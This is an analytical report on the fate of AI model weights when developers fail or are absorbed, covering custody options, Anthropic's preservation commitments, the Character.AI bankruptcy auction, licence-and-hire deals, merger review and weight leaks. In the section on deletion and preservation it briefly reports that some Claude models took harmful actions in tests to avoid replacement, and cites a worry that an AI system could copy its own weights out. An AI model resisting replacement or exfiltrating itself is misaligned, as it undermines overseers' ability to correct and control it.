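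Friedman models his scheme on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer becomes insolvent. But he worries that if the scheme waits until a developer has run out of money, its staff and assets might go to "even less scrupulous or adversarial actors", including foreign competitors. He therefore suggests that in some cases the scheme could pay out earlier, as a loan, to keep the company operating. The law would also have to cover whoever held the weights, because otherwise a newcomer could buy them and stay outside the scheme.

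**The government** could take custody of the weights by bidding for them at the auction. Congress could also let an agency take them, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, so creditors should lose little either way. The risk is in how the government then uses the weights. In the comments on *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one person predicted that if a developer closed voluntarily, the US government would demand its weights, chips and research, then give them to whoever had the best political connections. Another thought there was about a 50% chance that this would not happen. A law could allow an agency to store the weights but not run them, although a later government could change that law.

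### Deleting the weights or keeping them

**Deletion** is the only one of the six options that leaves nothing to steal or sell. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a developer discovering, months after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He argues that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because thieves could take them or an AI system could copy them out. A developer can delete such a model fairly freely while it is solvent, but once insolvent it must consider its creditors.

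Haggstrom was criticising a promise that Anthropic had just made. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. Its reasons were that some users value older models, that researchers can learn from them, and that the promise might discourage models from taking harmful actions to avoid replacement, as some Claude models did in tests. Anthropic also thinks models might conceivably have interests of their own.

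The company has since repeated the promise in its constitution for Claude, The Decoder reports. It has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not commit to doing the same for its other models.

The 2025 promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It includes no plan for what happens after that, and doesn't mention bankruptcy or a sale. It is unclear when the promise would end, because a company in Chapter 11 still exists and can survive as a shell after selling everything. A buyer of the weights would not have made this promise. The promise also makes it more likely that Anthropic's estate would contain a full archive of its models. The archive would apparently include Model 2, since Anthropic's staff use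 it heavily.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. *Proof of retention* proposes that a developer regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still has a particular file, without revealing the contents. Storing a model's files for thirty years would cost only about $10,000, and unlike escrow, the method creates no extra copies. But it can prove only that a copy exists, so it wouldn't help a buyer who wanted to confirm that the seller had kept nothing, or a regulator who had ordered a deletion.

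As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's article proposed that researchers study a dangerous model in a high-security facility with no network connection, then delete it permanently on a set date. For this plan to survive the developer's bankruptcy, the developer would need, while still solvent, to give an independent body the weights and the money to guard them.

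## How the bankruptcy court has handled the Character.AI sale

The Character.AI case is the best evidence of how closely a bankruptcy court examines a model's buyer, because no judge has yet had to decide who gets a frontier model. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, auctioned its models 50 days later and hopes to hand them over by the end of the year. As of December 6, the sale still needed approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

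### A company few people wanted to buy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and it lost key staff to Google in a 2024 deal. It also faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to self-harm and suicide. In August 2025, it hired an investment bank to find a buyer or new financing. The bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company decided it couldn't use. Rijo reported this in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026), citing a court declaration by the company's next banker. The parties liked the product and its users but thought the lawsuits and investigations made the company too risky.

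This fits the argument that legal risk drives away established buyers and leaves mainly newcomers with less to lose. The company's finances probably also deterred buyers. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At that rate, it would lose $21 million to $24 million in the 80 days between the filing and the planned closing. The actual loss is probably lower because most of the staff had already left, but the losses help explain why the company wanted a quick auction.

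### Disney's bid

In September 2026, Character.AI was negotiating with two parties. A committee of its independent directors compared the proposals in private, before the case reached a judge. The committee considered, among other things, whether the company could run its platform safely after a deal.

Character.AI signed a preliminary agreement with Disney on September 18. Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, including the chief executive, and expected to spend about $180 million over three years on their pay and retention bonuses, according to Rijo's *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (2026). Creditors have no claim on that money because it goes directly to the employees. They can seek payment only from the $20 million that Disney offered the company, of which Disney had paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy.

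Disney would pay $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a licence to its technology. The licence never expires and isn't exclusive to Disney. It covers nine patents and the code for training models, serving them to users and keeping them safe. It doesn't cover the app, the brand, users' records or the finished models.

Disney therefore budgeted nine times as much for the staff as for the licence and claims, and didn't ask for the weights. This is good evidence that weights are worth little without the people who work on them, although Disney may also have wanted to avoid owning models trained on children's chats.

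Without another buyer, the app would probably have closed. The company, which had about 20 employees left, would then have kept finished models it had no use for.

### The fight over the bidding rules

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice that set nine conditions for any buyer. They wanted a sale to address child safety, age checks, privacy and chatbots that posed as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). But they only warned bidders and reserved the states' right to object later, without asking the judge to do anything.

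The states' first formal objection, on October 23, was largely about money. Under the company's proposed rules, a rival had to bid at least $21.7 million to beat Disney. That sum covered Disney's $20 million, a $700,000 fee that Disney would receive if it lost, and another $1 million, presumably a minimum increase. The states argued that this minimum was too high because the company could keep $5.5 million of Disney's advance payment whoever won (Rijo, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, 2026).

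If a rival had offered $16 million, the company would have kept the $5.5 million and paid Disney its $700,000 fee, leaving $20.8 million. The rules would have excluded that bid, even though it would have brought in $800,000 more than Disney's deal. The states calculated that any offer above $15.2 million would have left creditors better off.

They also objected to releases, or promises not to sue, that Character.AI had given Disney and its own former chief executive before filing. A bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover money for creditors by suing over deals the company made shortly before it failed, and a release gives up that chance. The states asked the judge not to endorse the releases in an order about auction rules, but they didn't ask for the releases to be cancelled. Eight more states joined the objection on October 28 and called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt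 to buy releases", as quoted in Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). The US trustee filed a separate objection.

At a hearing on October 30, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule all the objections. His November 4 order let Disney keep both its fee and the $21.7 million floor. The company did move the auction from November 23 to December 1, giving other bidders a little more time. It also dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). That could matter to a creditor who never saw the notice, because consent is one of the five grounds for selling an asset free and clear.

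The judge had approved a process that didn't require bidders to meet the states' nine conditions. He had not rejected the conditions, because nobody had yet asked him to impose them.

### An opening bidder nobody had heard of

The day after the order, the company published a standard contract for anyone who wanted the assets outside Disney's deal. Rijo found that it contained none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, investigations and objections by attorneys general also wouldn't count as a "material adverse effect", the term for a setback serious enough to let a buyer withdraw. The company had lost so many potential buyers to legal risk that it understandably wanted one that couldn't back out over the same risk. But such terms appeal most to bidders who aren't very worried about regulators.

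On Saturday, November 14, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as its stalking horse for these assets. The bidder had existed for one day. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts, including missed payments on the contracts it wanted to keep. If someone outbid it, it would receive $350,000. The company told the court that it had no other connection to the bidder but did not say who owned the bidder.

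The choice would have taken effect without a hearing if nobody had objected by the evening of November 18. The company filed the signed 60-page contract on November 16, which left about two days to read it before the deadline.

That contract went further on users' data than the standard form, as Rijo showed in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. But those promises lapse when the sale closes, so the buyer would probably have no claim under them if it later found that one was untrue. The promises also don't protect users, and Smirks and Pangs made no privacy or safety commitments in the contract for the period after closing.

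The contract also required a court order with these terms:

- The company could transfer users' chats and account data without asking anyone for further consent.
- The buyer would have no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the closing.
- The order would not impose duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

The last of these matters most to anyone who wants a careful owner. If the judge added a safety condition that Smirks and Pangs disliked, the buyer could presumably refuse to close the sale. Character.AI would then have to find another buyer while still losing money.

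### The ombudsman and the hidden backer

On November 18, the US trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman. She had 19 days until the hearing, and the auction would come first. The Bankruptcy Code requires only seven days between an ombudsman's appointment and the hearing, but the 23andMe ombudsman had about two months and still had doubts. Thomson has to consider intimate conversations from millions of people, and possibly what the models learned from them.

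The next day, Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and make it harder for the business to compete in AI, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Investors often have good reasons to keep their plans private, but the bidder is a one-day-old company with no record to judge it by, so outsiders have almost nothing to examine except the people behind it.

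Judge Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Octave manages Octave Fund I, a venture fund that wholly owns Smirks and Pangs (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

Disclosure let the states and other bidders look into Octave before the auction, but it doesn't make Octave responsible for what its subsidiary, Smirks and Pangs, does. An investor in a limited liability company normally risks only the money it puts in, so users harmed after the sale would usually have to recover their losses from Smirks and Pangs itself.

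### What the states wanted left out of the sale

A coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected to the Smirks and Pangs deal on November 20. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and refuse its $350,000 fee. At a minimum, they wanted the sale to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. Jones notes that they also asked the judge to exclude the models trained on that data, citing the FTC's model deletion orders.

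The records cover more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes a press release in which the California attorney general said that the company linked each chat to the user's profile and gave risk scores to users it had flagged. A buyer could therefore learn what a person had told a "therapist" chatbot and whether the company had considered that person a risk.

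Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, warned in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) that the buyer would have no obligation to honour users' requests to delete their data, and that nothing would stop it from reselling the data. He fairly described what the contract left out, but privacy laws outside bankruptcy may still give some users a right to deletion.

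The states also argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. Of all their arguments, this one came closest to addressing whether the buyer would be careful, because it concerned how the new owner would run the service. The privacy arguments were about whether the company could hand over the records at all.

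The request about models depends on the data they were trained on. Character.AI acknowledges in its training disclosure that it trains on users' interactions and that the data may include personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model without the parental consent that the law requires for those under 13. No court has decided whether that is true. The judge could order the company to produce its records of each model's training data before he rules on the request.

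### What each winner gets

The auction took place on December 1. Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million and beat Immersive Holdings, which offered $22.5 million plus other consideration. Immersive became the backup bidder and can buy the platform if the winning deal does not close. Disney won its licence and claims for $20 million, the amount it had originally offered.

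| Asset | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models and their weights | Yes | No |
| Code for training, safety and serving models | Possibly, subject to Disney's licence | Licence only |
| Nine patents | Ownership | Licence only |
| App, website and brand | Yes | No |
| Adults' accounts and chats | Yes | No |
| Under-18s' accounts and chats | No | No |
| The company's legal claims | Not the ones Disney is buying | Some |
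| Staff | None come with the sale | Had already hired 66 |

Reports of the winning price differ because some count only cash. Character.AI announced a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Of that, $24.7 million is cash, which leaves a little over $7 million in other consideration. The company's announcement doesn't itemize the rest, but much of it is probably debts and missed contract payments that the buyer would take on, since the opening bid included these. Taking on a debt helps the other creditors but doesn't bring cash into the estate. Smirks and Pangs would also assume 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, three more than in its opening bid.

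The two deals would bring in only $37.2 million at closing, before the costs of the case are deducted. That includes the $12.5 million Disney still owes after its advance payment.

### Children's accounts and the models trained on their chats

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company promised that no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. The attorneys general had been demanding a similar commitment for weeks, and the company made it without a ruling from the judge. This is probably the clearest improvement their objections have produced.

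How much the company's wording protects depends on how it defines an under-18 user. If the company goes by the age on the account, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. So would a 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 15, even though the account may still contain those conversations. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which would include the 19-year-old's old conversations, but the company's wording may not cover them.

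The exclusion also leaves the children's records with a bankrupt company that has lost most of its staff. The announcement doesn't say whether the company will delete the records or who will protect them in the meantime.

The exclusion does not appear to cover the models. The announcement lists the AI models among the assets going to Smirks and Pangs, with no exception for any trained on children's chats. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, so newer models may have learned less from such chats, but older versions could have learned from several years of them. Excluding the chat files from the sale would not change the weights, so if Kentucky's allegation is right, the buyer will get models shaped partly by children's disclosures, even without receiving the disclosures themselves.

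### The company's case for the sale

Character.AI says the sale is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It argues that Smirks and Pangs is buying a running service, and that the records have to move with the service so that people can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. Some users have spent years building characters and would be upset to lose them. The company also says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

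The states reply that the company told users "we do not sell personal information". Under section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, much depends on whether the company's policy made an exception for the transfer of a whole business.

The 23andMe ruling partly helps the company. The judge in that case did not require customers' consent, in part because the staff and the privacy policy would stay the same. Smirks and Pangs' November contract does not commit it to keeping the privacy policy. Most of the employees who built and ran Character.AI now work for Disney, so users would have the same app run by largely different people.

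Writing the buyer's stated commitment into the sale order would be the simplest way to strengthen the company's case. If Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the existing standards, it should have little reason to object to a binding promise. If it refused, the judge would have good reason to doubt its public assurance.

### How closely the court has looked at the buyer

So far, the judge's main reported intervention over the buyer has been to make the company name the buyer's backer, which happened because someone challenged the deal. If nobody had objected, the auction rules would have let the company confirm a bidder without a hearing, even one with a secret owner and no history.

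The rules also made it harder to challenge the winning bidder after the auction. People could then raise new objections to the winner only if it had not already been a stalking horse, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Smirks and Pangs apparently benefited from this. Someone who learned about Octave in December could object to how the company ran the auction or to changes in the contract, but probably not to the choice of buyer. The states had objected in November, so they could still argue their objections at the hearing.

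At that hearing, Judge Shannon could approve the sale, refuse it or ask for better terms. Immersive's backup bid makes it less risky for him to ask. If he insisted on a safety condition that Smirks and Pangs rejected and Immersive accepted, the estate would lose $2.2 million in cash, plus or minus any difference in the non-cash parts of the two bids. The company was losing about that much each week when it filed for bankruptcy. If both bidders refused, the loss could be many times larger.

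Smirks and Pangs offered the most cash, and no evidence has emerged that Immersive would have been a safer buyer, so the judge has not had to choose between a higher price and better safety. If he approves the sale without conditions, that won't show how he would have treated a lower bid with strong safety promises.

A frontier model also might not get the same treatment. A companion chatbot mainly endangers its own users, so the dispute has centred on children, privacy and how the new owner will run the app. The main worry about a frontier model is that someone could steal or misuse the weights and harm people who have never used the product. None of the reported objections in this case concerned whether Smirks and Pangs could keep its models secure.

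A frontier developer's bankruptcy might draw more attention, including from national security officials, and richer companies might bid. But the states had unusually good grounds to intervene in Character.AI's case. Millions of their residents had accounts, the company had made promises about privacy, and Pennsylvania and Kentucky were among its 20 largest unsecured creditors. If a developer sold only the weights of a model trained on licensed text, there might be no user records to protect and no reason to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The Bankruptcy Code provides no equivalent official to advise the judge on whether a buyer can keep a dangerous model secure.

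## Who ended up with the models of other failed or absorbed developers

Few AI developers reach a bankruptcy auction. Most of the struggling ones whose fate is public first made a deal with a much larger company, usually a licence-and-hire deal. The companies that gained access to the models were mostly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This is only partly reassuring, because the developer keeps its own copy of the weights after such a deal and may have far fewer people to look after it.

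### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI trained its own models and ran Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan. Companies usually keep the terms of such deals secret, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated this one, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the terms with the prices removed. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* values the deal at $650 million.

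Besides making the job offers, Microsoft signed four agreements:

- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property as it stood on that date, including everything relevant to developing models and chatbots.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment for promising not to sue Microsoft over the hiring. They had to sign this before Microsoft made the job offers.
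- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- For a transition period, Microsoft would lend Inflection a team of the people it had just hired, to provide engineering and technical support.

Inflection still owned its models and could license them to anyone else. Pi's users and their data also stayed with Inflection, and Microsoft told the CMA that it had no plan to move them. Microsoft already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't want a second one. It said it took the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

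After the deal, both companies could use Inflection 2.5, the newest model. Inflection also offered it to other businesses through licensing partnerships and over the internet, including on Microsoft's cloud. Inflection kept Pi running under a new chief executive, but in August 2024 it began limiting free users' messages to reduce the load on its chips.

The support agreement matters most for safety. Inflection's new staff needed the old staff's help to keep the company's technology working, so they may well have needed help to guard it too. Departing staff tend to take with them the knowledge of where the copies are and who can open them, and the lent engineers eventually go back to their new employer. The CMA didn't examine Inflection's security, and no theft of its weights is publicly known.

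The CMA concluded that a developer's intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless people with the right expertise keep working on it, because the technology goes out of date so quickly. This supports scepticism about the value of weights as an asset, and the CMA has no stake in any bankruptcy.

### Adept, Covariant and Hume

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which trained models to operate ordinary software on a user's behalf. Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team. It also licensed Adept's models, its technology for AI agents and some of its datasets, reportedly for about $330 million. Adept said its original plan would have required it to spend a lot of effort raising money to train models. Adept kept its own copies of what it licensed to Amazon, and anyone could still download two small models it had published in 2023.

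Two months later, Amazon hired the three founders of Covariant, which trains models for warehouse robots, along with about a quarter of its employees. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to the models, and Covariant continued to serve its customers. In January 2026, Google hired Hume AI's chief executive and around seven of its engineers under another licensing agreement. Hume, which develops voice models, also stayed in business.

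After these deals, Covariant kept about three-quarters of its employees, which may well have been enough to maintain its models and their security, whereas Inflection had to rebuild almost from nothing. The share of staff who leave, and whether they include the people who control access to the weights, is probably a better indicator of the danger than the form of the deal.

### From Google's deal to Character.AI's bankruptcy

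In August 2024, Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and several of its top researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to its language models. Character.AI kept its app, its users and its own copies of the weights. Shazeer, the person Google most wanted from the deal, has since left Google for OpenAI, according to Siegler (2026) in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*.

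Much of Google's reported $2.7 billion fee went to buying out Character.AI's investors, according to accounts at the time. If all of it had stayed in the company, it would have covered losses of $9 million a month for 25 years. A large licence fee can therefore reward a developer's shareholders and still leave the company without enough money to keep a security team.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises 404 Media's report of what the company's last chief executive told the bankruptcy court. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, but its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. To save money, it moved to cheaper chips, cut staff and stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products. Instead, it further trained other developers' open-weight models. By 2026,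 it had roughly halved its computing bill to about $7 million a month, still more than its highest monthly revenue.

Many employees then quit because they doubted that the company would survive. Disney's hiring in September 2026 left 18 people to run the platform until a sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). They were responsible for a service with millions of users and presumably also for an archive of models built by people who had left years earlier. No public evidence suggests that anyone stole those models, but such a small staff would have had little time to check who could still open old files.

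Siegler blames Google for gutting Character.AI and thinks its licence proved effectively worthless. The blame is only partly fair, because the company was already spending far more than it earned and some of the events behind the lawsuits happened before the deal. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems. Google's deal probably hastened the failure by removing the people most able to build something cheaper or safer, but the company might well have failed anyway.

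The move to open-weight models also probably makes the 2026 auction's newer models less of a safety concern. Many of those that Smirks and Pangs is buying are probably modified versions of models that anyone can download. A careless owner would gain Character.AI's changes, including whatever the models learned from users' chats, but not a powerful base model it couldn't get elsewhere. The older models are different because Character.AI built them itself, and only it and perhaps Google have had them.

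Google's experience also shows that a licence doesn't protect a large company from being sued. Families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children also sued Google, and Fortune (2026) reported that both companies agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. Neither admitted liability. The risk of such lawsuits gives a large company a reason to consider the safety of what it licenses, but the settlement did not help Character.AI guard its own copies of the models.

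### Windsurf's two buyers

Windsurf, which made an AI-assisted code editor, was split between Google and Cognition within four days. OpenAI had planned to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. On July 11, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and a group of researchers, and to license some of the technology. On July 14, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it would buy the rest of the company. It got the product, the brand, the intellectual property and most of the remaining employees.

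The second sale quickly solved the problem that Inflection and Character.AI had faced. Windsurf had been without its leaders for only a weekend when its customers and code passed to Cognition, which had engineers who worked on similar products. Cognition presumably also got the weights of SWE-1, a family of coding models that Windsurf had trained itself. It is unclear whether Google's licence covers them.

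Windsurf relied heavily on other developers' models too, which gave those developers some power over who owned it. In June 2025, while OpenAI was expected to buy the company, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at a few days' notice. Anthropic restored access after Cognition took over. A developer that rents out a model can therefore cut off a customer whose owner it distrusts without going to court.

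### Companies that failed or sold cheaply

Some of the best-known AI companies that failed relied on other developers' models and had no important model of their own to pass on. When such a company fails, the main concerns are its code and its customers' data.

Builder.ai, usually described as an AI bankruptcy, had no important model that is publicly known. It promised to make apps easy to order, and human developers did much of the work. In May 2025, a lender seized about $37 million of its cash, and the company collapsed. Its American business, Engineer.ai Corp., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on June 2. Morgan Lewis writes that the case has focused partly on "AI washing", meaning exaggerated or invented claims about AI. It is unclear who ended up with the company's code and customer data.

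The lender's choice fits the sceptical view that AI assets make poor collateral. Cash was easy to take and certain to hold its value, while software that depended on the company's own developers might have sold for very little.

Humane, which made a small wearable AI assistant, sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP in February 2025 for $116 million, about half what it had raised from investors. HP got Humane's software platform, patents and many of its engineers. The device depended on outside models and Humane's servers, so most of its functions stopped working when Humane switched the servers off ten days later. Humane told customers it would then delete their data. Unlike in the Character.AI case, there was no reason to move the records, because HP didn't want the service.

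Stability AI, which trained the image generator Stable Diffusion and other important models, came close to failing in 2024. It owed large sums to suppliers, and its founder resigned as chief executive. New investors then put in a reported $80 million, and suppliers forgave some of its debts. Stability kept its model weights but came under new control. The change of control made little difference to safety for its best-known models, because Stability had already published their weights.

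### What competition authorities can review

A competition authority is the only official body likely to examine a licence-and-hire deal. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust authorities of large purchases. This duty can cover an exclusive licence, but it generally doesn't cover a non-exclusive licence or hiring. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on a developer's staff and technology without having to wait for approval.

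In the United States, the FTC nevertheless looked into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid a formal merger review. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that his agency would also look at whether such deals were structured to avoid review. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a lawsuit to undo a deal.

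The CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was legally a merger. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people on the open market and bought a licence. The CMA replied that a team and its shared know-how can be enough to count as a business if they allow the business's activities to continue under the new owner. Microsoft had acquired a team with established projects and ways of working, along with the rights to continue that work.

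The CMA also had to show that the deal met a size threshold. The deal would meet it if the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product in Britain and the deal increased that share. The CMA measured visits to chatbot websites, counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, and put the combined share at 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5%. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

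This threshold makes competition law a poor way to catch careless buyers. Microsoft qualified for review because it was already so large. A new company with no chatbot would have had no share for the deal to increase, so the CMA could not have used this test. The CMA would have needed the other main test, which depends on the acquired business's sales in Britain, and a failing developer may have few.

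Merger review also comes too late to protect weights. Microsoft announced the deal on March 19, 2024, and the CMA opened its formal inquiry on July 16 and decided on September 4. An authority can sometimes undo a merger by ordering a company to sell a factory or a brand. It can also order a company to delete files, but by then the company has had them for months.

In March 2025, the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA considered Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which was exclusive with some exceptions. The CMA treated a non-exclusive licence as part of a merger when nearly all the staff moved, but it didn't find a merger at OpenAI, where the licence was mostly exclusive and the staff stayed. The cases aren't perfectly comparable, because the question about OpenAI was whether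 Microsoft's existing influence had grown into control.

Stricter enforcement could weaken security. If an authority had blocked one of these deals by Google or Amazon, the developer might have raised more money and kept its staff, or it might have run out of cash and sold its weights to whoever was still interested. Authorities have good reasons to worry about a few companies absorbing every promising rival, but those companies are also among the best able to protect a dangerous model.

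### The record so far

The table covers ten companies and twelve deals. One company, Elon Musk's xAI, wasn't failing when Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, but it is the clearest case of a frontier developer changing owners. For Character.AI's auction, the table gives the cash price reported by The News International.

| Company and year | Route | Recipient | Price | What happened to the weights |
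|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Microsoft | $650 million | Inflection kept them; Microsoft has a licence |
| Stability AI, 2024 | Rescue by new investors | Same company | About $80 million (reported) | Stayed; the best-known models were already public |
| Adept, 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Amazon | About $330 million (reported) | Adept kept them; Amazon has a licence; later fate unknown |
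| Character.AI, 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Google | $2.7 billion (reported) | Character.AI kept them; Google has a licence |
| Covariant, 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Amazon | Not announced | Covariant kept them; Amazon has a licence |
| Humane, 2025 | Asset sale | HP | $116 million | Relied on outside models; fate of any of its own unknown |
| Builder.ai, 2025 | Bankruptcy | Unknown | Unknown | No important model known; fate of code and data unknown |
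| Windsurf, 2025 | Licence-and-hire | Google | $2.4 billion (reported) | Unknown whether the licence covers Windsurf's own models |
| Rest of Windsurf, 2025 | Acquisition | Cognition | Not announced | Presumably passed to Cognition |
| Hume, 2026 | Licence-and-hire | Google | Not announced | Hume stayed in business; licence terms unknown |
| xAI, 2026 | Acquisition | SpaceX | About $250 billion in shares | Stayed in xAI under its new parent |
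| Character.AI, 2026 | Bankruptcy auction | Smirks and Pangs | $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration | Due to pass to the buyer if the court approves; Google may still hold older models |

No frontier model is publicly known to have passed to a weaker owner through a sale. SpaceX was larger than xAI, and Musk controlled both. Smirks and Pangs is the only recipient in the table with no record of running a technology business, but the models it is buying are not frontier models.

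Inflection came closest to the feared outcome, although it never sold its weights. The CMA found that, at the time of Inflection's deal with Microsoft, Pi was broadly comparable to many of its competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. A model not far behind the best in the world therefore stayed with a company that had just lost nearly everyone who built it. Someone looking only at who bought or licensed models would record a transfer to Microsoft and miss that the weakened Inflection also kept the model.

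Twelve deals are too few to estimate how often weights reach careless owners, and they are not a random sample. They are public because the companies were famous, or because a court or regulator published documents. Private sales, including lenders' sales of seized weights, would mostly be missing from the sample.

Most of these deals also happened while the largest technology companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google wanted the staff, and licensed the developers' models largely as a by-product. If that competition eased, or if AI agents could do more of the researchers' work, large companies would have less reason to make such deals. More failing developers might then end up in court with their weights for sale, as Character.AI did.

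## Whether financial distress leads to leaks or open release

A developer can lose control of its weights without selling them. Someone authorized to hold a copy might leak it, or someone else might steal one. The developer might also publish the weights itself, perhaps because it is closing and wants its work to survive. Rules about who may buy a model would do little to prevent leaks, theft or open release.

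### Leaks by people who had permission

The two best-known leaks of weights both involved people outside the company. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers it had approved. Within days, the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to a 2023 letter in which two U.S. senators asked Meta what it had done to prevent this. Even after the leak, Meta shared its next model more widely. That June, VentureBeat described its plans for a version that businesses could use, and in July Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

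In January 2024, an anonymous user posted the model "miqu-1-70b" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The model was a compressed copy of an old one that Mistral had built from Llama 2. It still beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files, and joked that the poster "might consider attribution".

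Meta and Mistral both favoured open models, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well a more secretive developer protects its best weights. They do show that when a developer shares copies of its weights, their security depends on every recipient's care.

No closed developer is publicly known to have lost control of its weights in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, however, a wrong setting left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents open to the public, including details of an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. A month later, outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model through one of the company's vendors, reportedly by guessing its location, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. They didn't get the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

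### Theft by insiders and outsiders

The best-documented insider theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential information while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. They might help someone build machines for training models, but the prosecutors' list of stolen secrets doesn't include any model weights.

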